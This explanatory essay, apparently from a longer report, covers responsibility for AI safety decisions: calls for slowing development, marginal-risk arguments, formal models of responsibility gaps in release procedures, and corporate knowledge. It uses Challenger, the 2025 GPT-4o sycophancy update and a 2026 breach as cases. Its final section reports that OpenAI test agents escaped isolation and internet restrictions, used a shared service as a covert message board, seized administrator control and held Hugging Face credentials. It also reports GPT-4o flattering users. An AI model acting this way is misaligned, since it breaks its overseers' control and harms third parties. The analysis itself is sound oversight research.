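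On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry had to improve its models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

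Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, sum up the leaders as saying that AI is improving too quickly and that no company can slow down by itself. The second claim is false if it means that no company can slow its own work, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Anthropic held back its new models two months after the September statements. The claim is true if it means that no company can slow the others, but that excuses very little, since nobody had accused Anthropic of failing to control OpenAI. The most reasonable reading is that a company that slowed down alone could lose years of work and its place among the leaders while making the world little or no safer.

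On that reading, the companies resemble the drivers in an example of Pettit's, who are speeding close together. Each driver has the excuse that braking would have caused an even worse accident, although together they are plainly driving too fast. Each company has a similar excuse if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would leave careless developers in charge.

But a company differs from a driver in a convoy in important ways. A driver who brakes hard causes a crash within seconds, whereas the harm from a company's pause is uncertain and may take years to appear. Drivers can also ease off the accelerator without braking, and Amodei was asking for slower progress, not a halt. Most importantly, drivers who chose to speed can't fully excuse themselves by pointing out that it is now dangerous to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing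 power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Signing such contracts makes it much more expensive for a company to slow down later, and the company can foresee this when it signs.

Hardship is also a weaker excuse than inability. Knudsen's prisoner cannot help his friend, but a company that would lose customers by waiting can still wait. At the Dublin workshop, Collins defended the claim that no duty is too demanding for a collective agent. This is too strong, because a company's losses fall on its staff, its investors and the people its products would have helped, and their interests count. But the claim is partly right. A person may refuse to ruin her life for strangers because it is the only life she has, and if List is right that companies are not conscious, a company has no life of that kind to ruin. Losing a lead over a rival is also not much of a sacrifice in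 itself.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic was as constrained as the drivers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race encourages recklessness, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while describing a $30 trillion market. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The leading company does have more room to slow down than its competitors. But under version 3.0, a commercial lead would not have triggered Anthropic's promise to delay, which required clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model.

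### Whether companies must build a group that can act

If a single company can't slow the industry, the argument from ability is hard to extend to all the companies together. The industry has no procedure for making decisions, so it is not the kind of group that Collins thinks can have duties to act. Everyone may agree that something ought to happen when no agent exists that ought to do it, which Collins calls a collective duty gap. She argues that the separate agents then have duties to "collectivize", meaning to take steps towards forming a group that can do what is needed. On this view, AI companies should organise themselves, as should the passengers in Virginia Held's subway example.

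Schwenkenbecher (2014) argues in *Joint Moral Duties* that people in an unstructured group can hold a duty jointly without first becoming an organisation, and that this explains such cases better than individual duties to cooperate do. Knudsen adds that such a group can act as a group only if its members' abilities work through the relations between them and the group's action adjusts to changes as it goes along. Several companies would meet this condition if each watched the others and adjusted its own pace accordingly, but not if they just happened to slow down in the same month.

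In the short run, Collins and Schwenkenbecher would ask the companies to do much the same things: talk, make offers and let others check that they are keeping their word. Their disagreement matters more if the companies do nothing. Collins would then hold that each company has failed in its own duty to organise, and Schwenkenbecher that they have also failed in a duty they shared to slow down.

How much organising a slowdown would take depends on the kind of problem the companies face. Axios described it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Promises alone would achieve little, so someone would have to punish companies that broke them. But if the leaders meant what they said in September, each would rather slow down as long as the others did too. In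 this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game, the main obstacle is doubt about what the others are doing, so inspection could be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows which game they are in, and Anthropic may be in a different one from a rival that is behind.

Conditional promises will not remove the doubt by themselves. If two companies each promise to delay provided that the other does, both can race without breaking their promises. One has to delay first, or someone has to arrange for them to delay together. Anthropic and OpenAI took a small step of this kind in September, when both committed to giving outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that far more hostile rivals have managed to check on each other. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

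Cooperation between AI companies faces serious obstacles. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to. Still, a handful of companies whose leaders can telephone one another are much easier to organise than the millions of polluters behind climate change, which one speaker at the Dublin workshop used as his example of a duty gap.

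A company that cites the collective action problem as its reason for not acting alone takes on a duty to help solve that problem. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic on this ground, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should have pressed for it harder than it had by March 2026. Amodei's public appeals since then partly answer this criticism. It would apply in full to a company that used the same excuse and then lobbied against regulation.

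### Marginal risk as a defence

Like the excuse that a company can't slow the others, a company may argue that its own model adds little to a danger that already exists. Williams and colleagues report that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They grant that the idea has some intuitive appeal, since a company may reasonably ask why it should spend money on protections that do not make anyone safer. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on such an argument, but they could approve an unsound one.

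To know that its added risk is small, a company has to establish that a competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's protections are weaker, and that lowering its own protections would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies struggle to establish such things even about their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still unsure whether the model needed them. It would know much less about a competitor's model, and it would have a commercial reason to assume that the competitor's safeguards are weak.

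Even with perfect information, the total in the hospital case stays the same only if the gang knows that the rival's model can do the job, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely, because models have different strengths that attackers can combine. For accidents, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to it directly.

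The argument is weakest for the risk that a model escapes human control. If each company's model carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, a second company raises the total to almost 2%, and ten companies raise it to about 9.6%. Each of the ten can truthfully say that it added no more than one percentage point. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. They also fear a faster decline, in which the least responsible company lowers its protections and the others follow.

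Their most instructive example comes from the law. A man works at five asbestos mines during his career, none of which protects its workers, and exposure at any two is enough to make him fatally ill. If any single mine had taken precautions, he would still have fallen ill. Courts in some jurisdictions would nevertheless hold all five liable. Porter and colleagues' test for causes gives the same result. His exposure at any one mine was enough to make him ill when combined with his exposure at another, and neither was enough alone. Each mine was therefore a cause of his illness, even though none made a difference by itself.

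A company can therefore legitimately consider marginal risk when deciding what to do, since it affects how much good a precaution would achieve. But low marginal risk is a poor defence after harm has occurred. The company may still have helped cause the harm, and if it once recognised a danger and then weakened its protections to match a rival's, it will struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. In the hospital case, the executive might have concluded from the rival's model that a delay would save few lives. But she could not have known how much risk her own model added without knowing how well its filter worked, so the comparison with the rival gave the company no reason to leave the filter untested.

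## Who could have prevented a release: committees and successive approvals

If a company releases a dangerous model that it had a duty to keep off the market, an investigator will want to know who inside the company could have stopped the release. Logicians and computer scientists have recently defined this question precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They study the power to prevent an outcome, which is different from fault, since someone who could have stopped a release may have had good reason to allow it. Small differences in a release procedure can greatly affect who has that power, and under some ordinary procedures nobody has it.

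### Working back from the outcomes

Much of this work starts from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated the principle in 1969 to argue against it. He imagined a man who freely does something that a hidden bystander would have made him do if he had hesitated. The man could not have avoided doing it, but he still seems responsible. The formal work still uses the principle as a first approximation.

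Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, interpret "could have done otherwise" strictly. A person is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it happened and, at some point, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. There is diffusion of responsibility if two or more people meet this test for the same outcome, and a responsibility gap if nobody does.

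To apply the test, we draw the decision as a tree. Each branching point is one person's turn to choose, and each end has a result, such as "released" or "not released". To find when the chief executive could have guaranteed that a model was not released, we mark every end with that result and work backwards. Where it is her turn, we mark the point if at least one of her options leads to a marked point. Where it is somebody else's turn, we mark the point only if all the options do. The marked points are her winning positions for preventing the release. If the process passed through one of them and the company still released the model, she is counterfactually responsible for the release. To find who is responsible for a refusal, we start instead from the ends at which the company releases the model.

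### Two approvals

Suppose a company releases a model only if its safety group approves it and the chief executive then approves it too. Anthropic's two deciding officers seem to have vetoes of this kind. The safety group could have blocked the release by refusing, and so could the chief executive once the model reached her. If the company releases the model, both are counterfactually responsible, so neither can say that the other's approval left them unable to prevent the release.

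Responsibility works differently for refusals. If the group approves a release and the chief executive refuses it, she is responsible for the refusal, because she could have released the model. But if the group refuses, nobody is responsible. The group could not have guaranteed a release, since the chief executive might have refused, and she never got to decide.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a real procedure with the same form. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both the state's clemency board and the governor support it. If the board refuses clemency to a prisoner who later proves to be innocent, neither the board nor the governor ever had the power to guarantee that he lived. If the governor decides first, the same responsibility gap arises when the governor refuses.

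The harm from a dangerous model comes from an approval, rather than from a refusal as in the clemency case. Two vetoes therefore work well for releases, since everyone with a veto is responsible for what gets through. The same rule would work badly for withdrawing a model already on the market. If the safety group and the chief executive both had to agree to a withdrawal, the group could refuse, and a dangerous model would stay available with nobody counterfactually responsible.

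### Advice

If the group only makes a recommendation, as at OpenAI, the chief executive can guarantee a release or a refusal from the start, so she alone is counterfactually responsible for either one. A member of the group might know that no one has tried to break the model's filter and leave this out of the recommendation. That member is still not counterfactually responsible for the release, because the chief executive could have released the model whatever the group advised. This may be a fair account of who had the power to decide, but it doesn't fully explain who deserves blame.

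The result also assumes that nobody can overrule the chief executive. If a board can reverse her decision before launch, whether she chose to release or not, then only the board can guarantee either outcome. Under the definition, the board alone is then responsible, even for a release it never discussed. A board that hears about a release only afterwards had no such power. Which of them is responsible can therefore depend on when the board must be told, and OpenAI's framework has no rule about this.

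An adviser can also determine part of a decision. Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, gives the example of a professor who is hiring someone to study AI ethics and asks an assistant to cut eight applicants to a shortlist of five. The assistant drops everyone with a background in ethics, and the professor then picks someone with no background in AI, so the new employee knows neither subject. The assistant only helped with the selection, but ensured that whoever was hired would know no ethics. A safety group that chooses which safeguards the chief executive considers has a similar power, even if its role is officially advisory.

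### A vote

Finally, suppose that three people vote at the same time and the majority decides. No one can guarantee a release or a refusal, because the other two might vote the other way. Even if all three vote for release, nobody is counterfactually responsible. The same is true if they vote two to one for release. Each of the two in favour was pivotal, since changing their vote would have changed the result, but neither could have guaranteed a refusal.

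Voting aloud, one after another, removes only part of this gap. If the first two voters disagree, the third decides and is responsible for the result. If the first two both vote for release, the third vote no longer matters. The first voter could not have guaranteed a refusal, and the second could only have left the decision to the third, so nobody is responsible for the release.

### Elected dictators

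These examples are instances of general results. Naumov and Tao call a person a dictator at a point in a procedure if, from that point, the person can guarantee any of the possible results. They call a procedure an "elected dictatorship" if every path through it reaches a point where someone is a dictator. For instance, a safety group might read the test results and send routine models to the head of product and dangerous ones to the chief executive, and whoever receives a model decides alone. The group cannot guarantee any result because it only chooses who decides, and the person it chooses is the only one responsible.

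Naumov and Tao proved that when people act in turn on a yes-or-no decision and know all the earlier moves, a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. An elected dictatorship has no gap because the dictator could always have guaranteed the other result.

A short argument proves the other half. If a procedure is not an elected dictatorship, it can run to the end without anyone ever being able to guarantee both results. Suppose that, at the first point in such a run where someone can guarantee one result, the safety group can guarantee a refusal. Nobody else can then guarantee a release, because the group could stop them, and the group can't guarantee one either, because that would make it a dictator. If the group now follows its plan for a refusal, the others can always act so that it never gains the power to force a release. The process then ends in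 a refusal, and nobody could have guaranteed a release at any point, so nobody is responsible for the refusal. In the two-approval procedure, this happens when the group refuses at once.

*Diffusion of Responsibility* addresses the opposite problem, in which more than one person could have prevented the same result. Naumov and Tao prove that when people act in turn with full information, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, however many possible results there are. They do this by reducing a procedure to its smallest equivalent version, for example by merging consecutive moves by the same person. In the central step of the proof, someone could have ended the process by refusing but passed it to a colleague who could either release or refuse. If the colleague releases the model, both of them could have prevented the release, so there is diffusion. A procedure without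 diffusion can therefore never let one person end the matter early while leaving someone else a real choice. In the reduced version, this means that the last person to move can choose any result, and the earlier moves only determine who that person is.

With just two people, a procedure without diffusion must have a dictator from the start. One can think of the two as playing a finite game in which the first to become dictator wins. One player in such a game always has a winning strategy, and since that player can be sure of becoming dictator, they already are the dictator.

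A company that eliminated diffusion would therefore also eliminate gaps, but only by leaving each decision to one person. Eliminating gaps would not necessarily eliminate diffusion. Under the US Constitution, Congress can reject a bill or pass it and override a presidential veto, so it is a dictator in this technical sense and there is never a gap. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

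### Diffusion as a safeguard

Diffusion of responsibility seems desirable for dangerous releases, although Naumov and Tao call it generally undesirable because it can lead to a "circle of blame", in which each party points to another. Naumov describes the launch procedure for American Minuteman missiles, in which the President must authorise a launch and two officers must then turn separate keys at the same time. Each of the three could prevent a launch, so all three would be counterfactually responsible for one. Few people would want a simpler procedure in which only one of them could prevent it.

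Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a design goal. A procedure has "k-oversight" if at least k agents are counterfactually responsible for every harmful outcome. Two-oversight protects against one rogue or careless agent, and three-oversight protects against two who collude. Their main theorem is that if a company can achieve k-oversight by redistributing control over the steps of a procedure, it can do so with exactly k agents. They also give a fast method for finding such an arrangement or showing that none exists.

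By this standard, the two-approval procedure gives two-oversight over releases, and a third required approval would make it three-oversight. A committee of fifty people who can only comment adds no oversight. Mohsen and Naumov count only harmful outcomes, so the gap for refusals matters to them only if refusing the model was itself the harm. Their approach suits release decisions better than the demand for a single responsible person, if people use their vetoes. Experiments can test whether people do so when they know that others also have a veto.

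### Degrees of responsibility

Many people will find it hard to accept that nobody is responsible when three people vote unanimously for a dangerous release. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this conclusion by making responsibility a matter of degree. A voter's degree of responsibility for the result is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's own vote became pivotal.

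In a committee of five that votes 3–2 for release, each member of the majority could have prevented the release by switching their vote, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. After a 4–1 vote, one other person would also have had to switch, so each member of the majority has a degree of 1/2. After a 5–0 vote, two others would also have had to switch, so each member has a degree of 1/3. Those who voted against release have a degree of 0. The degrees add up to 3 after the 3–2 vote and to 5/3 after the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

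So the more people approve a release, the less responsible each of them is. This is a reasonable measure of how close each person came to being decisive, but an awkward basis for blame. A member who persuades the last doubter to vote for release lowers her own degree of responsibility, along with that of everyone else who already supported it.

A committee's votes may also carry unequal weight. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later treatment of the same approach, gives an example in which one voter controls eight votes and can split them. That voter has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the result. A voter with fewer votes has a degree of 1/2, because that voter would become pivotal if the larger one split the eight votes evenly.

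Unlike counterfactual responsibility, this measure can take account of advice. If the chief executive released the model because the safety group recommended it, and would have followed the opposite advice, the release depended on both her and the group, so each has a degree of 1. If she would have released the model whatever the group said, the group has a degree of 0.

The measure also applies to the rival company in the invented hospital case. Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is only 1/2, because one other fact would have to change before the bottle's breaking depended on her throw, and Billy's is 0. By analogy, if the gang would otherwise have used the rival's model, the company's release has a degree of 1/2 for the attack,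 even though its own model did all the damage. That seems too generous to the company. The facts alone also don't settle the number, because according to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Suzy's degree depends on which alternative situations the causal model allows.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility she should expect to have, given what she knew before acting. They suggest that what she ought to have known may sometimes matter more. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

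If a member of the committee of five votes for release while thinking that each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way, her degree of blame for the release, averaged over the possible votes, is about 0.52, even if the vote turns out to be unanimous. If she was certain that the other four would vote for release, it is 1/3. Members of a careless committee who expect each other to approve a release would therefore each be blamed less for approving it. Chockler and Halpern do not offer their definitions as a complete account of moral blame, and they point out that the definitions deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives.

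### Contributing to a release without controlling it

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, drop the requirement that a person could have guaranteed a different result. On their account, people who can plan and tell right from wrong are responsible for an outcome if their actions helped to cause it and they had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. They use the test for causes that Porter and colleagues recommend, under which an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome.

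If three people vote unanimously for a release, any two of the votes would have been enough. Each vote belongs to a pair that would not have been enough without it, so each helped to cause the release. Each voter could also have avoided contributing by voting against it. All three are therefore responsible, which closes the responsibility gap. This conclusion is much closer to how most people would judge the case.

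The table applies the three approaches to the same decisions. The rows involving the chief executive are based on the assumption that she would have followed the group's advice or, where the group refused, approved the model.

| Decision | Counterfactually responsible | Degree of responsibility | Responsible on Braham and van Hees's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approvals needed; both approve | Group and chief executive | 1 each | Group and chief executive |
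| Both approvals needed; group refuses | Nobody | 1 for the group | Group |
| Group advises release; chief executive releases | Chief executive | 1 each | Group and chief executive |
| Three vote 3–0 for release | Nobody | 1/2 each | All three |
| Three vote 2–1 for release | Nobody | 1 for each of the two in favour | The two in favour |

Braham and van Hees identify a different problem, which they call fragmentation, where people may be responsible for different features of the same outcome. Their example is a hiring committee, but a launch decision can have the same form. Suppose a committee of three has to choose among a public launch without a filter, a public launch with one, and a launch only to selected customers without one. Each option gets one vote, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of the option they voted for, the public launch without a filter.

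The member who wanted a filter is partly responsible for the launch being public, because her vote helped produce the tie and she could have voted to restrict the launch to selected customers. She is not responsible for the missing filter. The member who wanted to restrict the launch is responsible for the missing filter but not for the launch being public. The danger came from launching publicly without a filter, and only the chair is responsible for both choices.

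Braham and van Hees prove that if there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure without gaps or fragmentation must have a dictator. They would rather accept fragmentation than gaps, because a gap could let culpable managers escape blame. But they think fragmentation makes it harder to compare people's responsibility and gives anyone who wants to avoid blame something to argue about. For a safety review, fragmentation still seems preferable. An investigator can do more with the finding that one person argued for the public launch and another against the filter than with the finding that nobody was responsible.

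Even their account leaves some gaps in responsibility. Suppose that two testers must each check one half of a system, cannot talk to each other, and happen to choose the same half. Neither could have made a choice that was less likely to leave something untested, so neither is responsible for the omission. The remedy is to let them talk or to assign each of them a half.

The discursive dilemma is more controversial. Braham and van Hees regard a dishonest vote as a reasonable option, so they hold the three reviewers responsible for the release that all of them opposed. If honesty rules out such a vote, they accept that there is a gap, which they call a "normative void". For safety reviewers, whose honest findings a company needs, the gap seems real. In *The Problem of No Hands* (2022), Duijf and Van De Putte investigate whether gaps can arise even if dishonest voting is allowed. According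 to Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Duijf and Van De Putte found the exact conditions under which gaps exist in settings like this one.

### Delay, ignorance and groups within the company

Naumov and Tao's theorem about gaps depends on there being only two possible outcomes. With three, there can be no gap even without an elected dictator. Suppose that the safety group can refuse a model permanently or approve it, and that the chief executive can then release or delay an approved model. Neither is an elected dictator, because the group cannot guarantee a release and the chief executive cannot refuse a model permanently. If the group refuses the model, it is responsible because it could have prevented the permanent refusal by approving it. If the chief executive delays the model, she is responsible because she could have released it. If she releases it, both are responsible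 because either could have prevented the release.

This procedure differs from the two-approval one only in that it counts the chief executive's "no" and the group's "no" as different results. Someone who cares only about whether the model comes out this year would treat both as refusals, and the gap would return. So whether a procedure has a gap depends partly on how one describes the results, and a company could create or remove a gap on paper by renaming them.

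How the outcome is described also matters for the hospital deaths. If the gang could have used the rival's model instead, nobody in the company could have guaranteed that the patients lived, so on Naumov and Tao's definition nobody there is counterfactually responsible for the deaths. Thompson's advice to describe the outcome narrowly helps here, because everyone who had a veto could have guaranteed that the company did not release the model with an untested filter.

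People also have to decide without full information. Naumov mentions a 2017 council election in northern England in which the candidates tied and drew straws to settle it. The loser could have won by pulling the other straw, but it would be absurd to hold him responsible for losing. Researchers therefore add the condition that the person knew which action would prevent the outcome. This condition excuses very few people in a release decision, because anyone with a veto knows that using it will stop the release. They may not know that the model is dangerous, but counterfactual responsibility does not depend on that knowledge. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame handles this kind of ignorance better.

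These analyses often treat a whole group as one agent, as Naumov and Tao do with Congress. If the safety group's seven members vote by majority, none of them could have blocked the model alone. Under the two-approval rule, a collectivist who thinks the group is an agent can say that the group and the chief executive were both responsible for the release, but an individualist using the same definition has to say that only the chief executive was.

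A chief executive's veto may also be insufficient to prevent a release. If the company would have replaced her with someone willing to approve the model, her refusal would only have postponed the release. In that case, she had no strategy that guaranteed a different result, though the people who could replace her may have had one.

### Responsibility for a gap

One way to close some of these gaps is to hold responsible whoever removed the last chance of a different result. Researchers call this responsibility for "seeing to" an outcome. When the safety group refuses a model under the two-approval rule, it sees to the refusal and so is responsible for it, as most people would say. Naumov counts a person as responsible if they meet either this test or the counterfactual one.

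When people act in turn, however, at most one of them can see to any given outcome, so this test alone tends to single out whoever acted last. Naumov applies it to a simplified version of the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The driver can stop the car or hand control to the autopilot, and the autopilot can stop the car or hand control back. Both could have prevented the death, but under this test only the driver saw to it that Herzberg died. The driver was also the only person the law held liable.

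Jiang and Naumov propose a different repair, which they call higher-order responsibility. A person is second-order responsible for a harm if nobody is counterfactually responsible for it and that person could have ensured that either the harm did not happen or somebody was counterfactually responsible for it. In their example, a member of a conference committee who fails to review an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, nobody is counterfactually responsible, but the chair is second-order responsible. Similarly, nobody in the hospital case had the job of attacking the filter, so whoever could have given someone that job is second-order responsible for the filter going untested.

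The clemency board is also second-order responsible, because its refusal to support the innocent prisoner ensured that nobody would be responsible for the execution. If the board had supported the prisoner, the governor would have had to decide and would have been responsible for an execution.

There can be gaps at this level too. If the conference chair falls ill and nobody takes over, no one is second-order responsible for the missing review. We can then ask who could have prevented that gap, and repeat the question at higher levels. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n people each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible at some level no higher than n. Checking a complicated procedure for gaps can take an impractical amount of computation, but a release procedure with four or five steps is easy to check by hand.

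Higher-order responsibility does not always pick out an individual, although Jiang and Naumov also argue that it does so where group responsibility would spread the blame. Suppose three people vote aloud on a release and the first two vote in favour. Either of them could have closed the responsibility gap by voting against the release, because any release would then have required the third person's deciding vote. Both are therefore second-order responsible, and they can blame each other as easily as they could under group responsibility.

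If the three vote at the same time, none of them has higher-order responsibility for the gap, because none could have prevented it by ensuring that the others disagreed. But whoever chose to hold a vote is second-order responsible for the gap if they could have given the decision to the chief executive instead, since someone would then have been responsible for a release. Miller's "caretakers", who shape a group's rules, have much the same role. At OpenAI, where the chief executive or a designated person can approve changes to the release procedure, the caretaker may well be the same person who decides on releases.

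## What a company knows when no one employee knows it

A veto is of little use to someone who does not know that the model is dangerous. Blame usually requires knowledge too, or at least good reason to know. When a large company divides its work among many people, it also divides what they know. In the invented hospital case, the testers knew how often the model could break into hospital systems, and the engineers who built the filter presumably knew that no one had attacked it. If the two groups never talked, perhaps no single person knew that the company was about to release a dangerous model behind an untested filter, but it is less clear whether the company itself knew.

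### Leaders, staff and the well-run company

On the narrowest account, a company knows only what its leaders know. English criminal law took this view in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). A supermarket's poster advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the cheap packs had run out, because the shop manager had not checked. The House of Lords cleared the company because a shop manager was not part of its "directing mind". This rule stops courts from convicting a company over something that a junior employee noticed and never mentioned. But it also gives executives a reason to avoid reading test results, because the company stays innocent if they don't know what the results show.

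American courts have sometimes counted the combined knowledge of a company's employees as the company's own. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had thirty-one times withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, another a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies split up knowledge and that the "aggregate of those components constitutes the corporation's knowledge of a particular operation." Otherwise, a company could escape the law by dividing its work finely enough.

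Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine, and it has many critics. In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that others had read too much into the case. To convict, the jury needed more than added-up knowledge. It also had to find that the bank broke the rule wilfully, for instance through "flagrant organizational indifference". In 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington threw out a fraud verdict against the contractor SAIC because a similar instruction let the jury find that the company had knowingly made false claims even if nobody there knew they were false.

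Adding up facts is also different from drawing a conclusion from them. If a teller knows that a customer withdrew $12,000 and a colleague knows that the bank must report anything over $10,000, the conclusion is obvious, and the bank has every reason to make sure somebody draws it. Safety evidence is rarely this simple. One engineer may notice an odd file and another may see unusual network traffic, but it may take considerable skill to realise that together they mean a model is escaping its test environment. Two observations that nobody has connected would not pass Collins's functionalist test for an organisation's beliefs. The doctrine is therefore most convincing when connecting the facts would have been routine.

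A company can also be judged by what a well-run company would have known. Australia's federal criminal code takes a similar approach to negligence. A company can be negligent when its conduct is viewed as a whole, even if no individual was, and evidence of this can include a "failure to provide adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons". Because this standard concerns what a company ought to know, it supports a charge of carelessness but not of deliberate wrongdoing. It also invites hindsight, because after a disaster the important warning stands out from hundreds that came to nothing. But a company cannot meet the standard by keeping its leaders ignorant, and applying it doesn't require pretending that facts scattered among employees were a belief held by the company.

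### How warnings lost force before the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how a warning can move up an organisation through the proper channels and still lose most of its meaning. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In one of its booster rockets, hot gas had leaked through a joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal.

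Engineers had found damage to these rings on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, decided that it was within a safe margin and cleared the next flight. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them, and slightly worse damage then seemed like a small change. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Some signs of danger were mixed, since a flight with ring damage might be followed by several without it, and others became so routine that they no longer alarmed anyone.

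Before each launch, NASA held reviews at four levels, beginning with the contractors and ending with its most senior officials. At the lowest level, engineers argued over measurements and test conditions. Each higher review covered more of the shuttle in less time, so the presentations became shorter and tended to omit the doubts while keeping the conclusion. Officials at the top heard that the joint was an acceptable risk, as the engineers had decided, but they didn't hear how unsure the engineers had been. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can hide information from its members, even if nobody is trying to conceal anything.

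On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their data, which did not prove that cold had caused the damage. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, including a rule of thumb that an engineer's worry counts for little without supporting numbers.

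Nobody could say that the leaders knew about the danger, but people at NASA and its contractor together knew nearly all the relevant facts. The fault, which neither description captures, was that the reviews passed on decisions without the uncertainty behind them. A well-run organisation would have kept track of that uncertainty, though it is harder to show that it would also have cancelled the launch.

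### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

OpenAI made a similar mistake on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

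Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and did not identify flattery as the problem. The standard tests and a trial of the update with a small number of users both gave good results. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests used to decide on launches measured it. The people deciding on the launch knew about the testers' doubts, weighed them against the good results and went ahead. OpenAI later wrote that the testers "were picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics" (quoted in FXStreet, 2025).

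The warning reached the people who could act on it, so better communication alone would not have helped. They knew that there was a doubt but not what it was about. OpenAI as a whole had more information. The update used a new training signal based on users' ratings of answers. OpenAI later explained, FXStreet reported, that such ratings can favour agreeable answers and that the new signal had weakened the one keeping flattery in check. Someone who had connected the new signal with the testers' unease and the earlier discussions might have guessed what was wrong. A well-run company would at least have tested for a risk that its own staff had been discussing, as OpenAI more or less conceded.

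Users complained within a couple of days, Sam Altman announced that a fix was coming, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company answered to its users quickly and fairly frankly, and it promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. Whoever made the launch decision could have stopped it, but OpenAI's account refers only to "we", and no named person answered for overruling the testers.

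### OpenAI's agents from May to July 2026

The record of who knew what is much fuller for the Hugging Face breach. The agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were supposed to work separately and, in many of the tests, without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions and used a shared software service as an improvised message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

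| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced unusual activity to agents using the message board in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
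| 17 July | Staff learned that Hugging Face had announced a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

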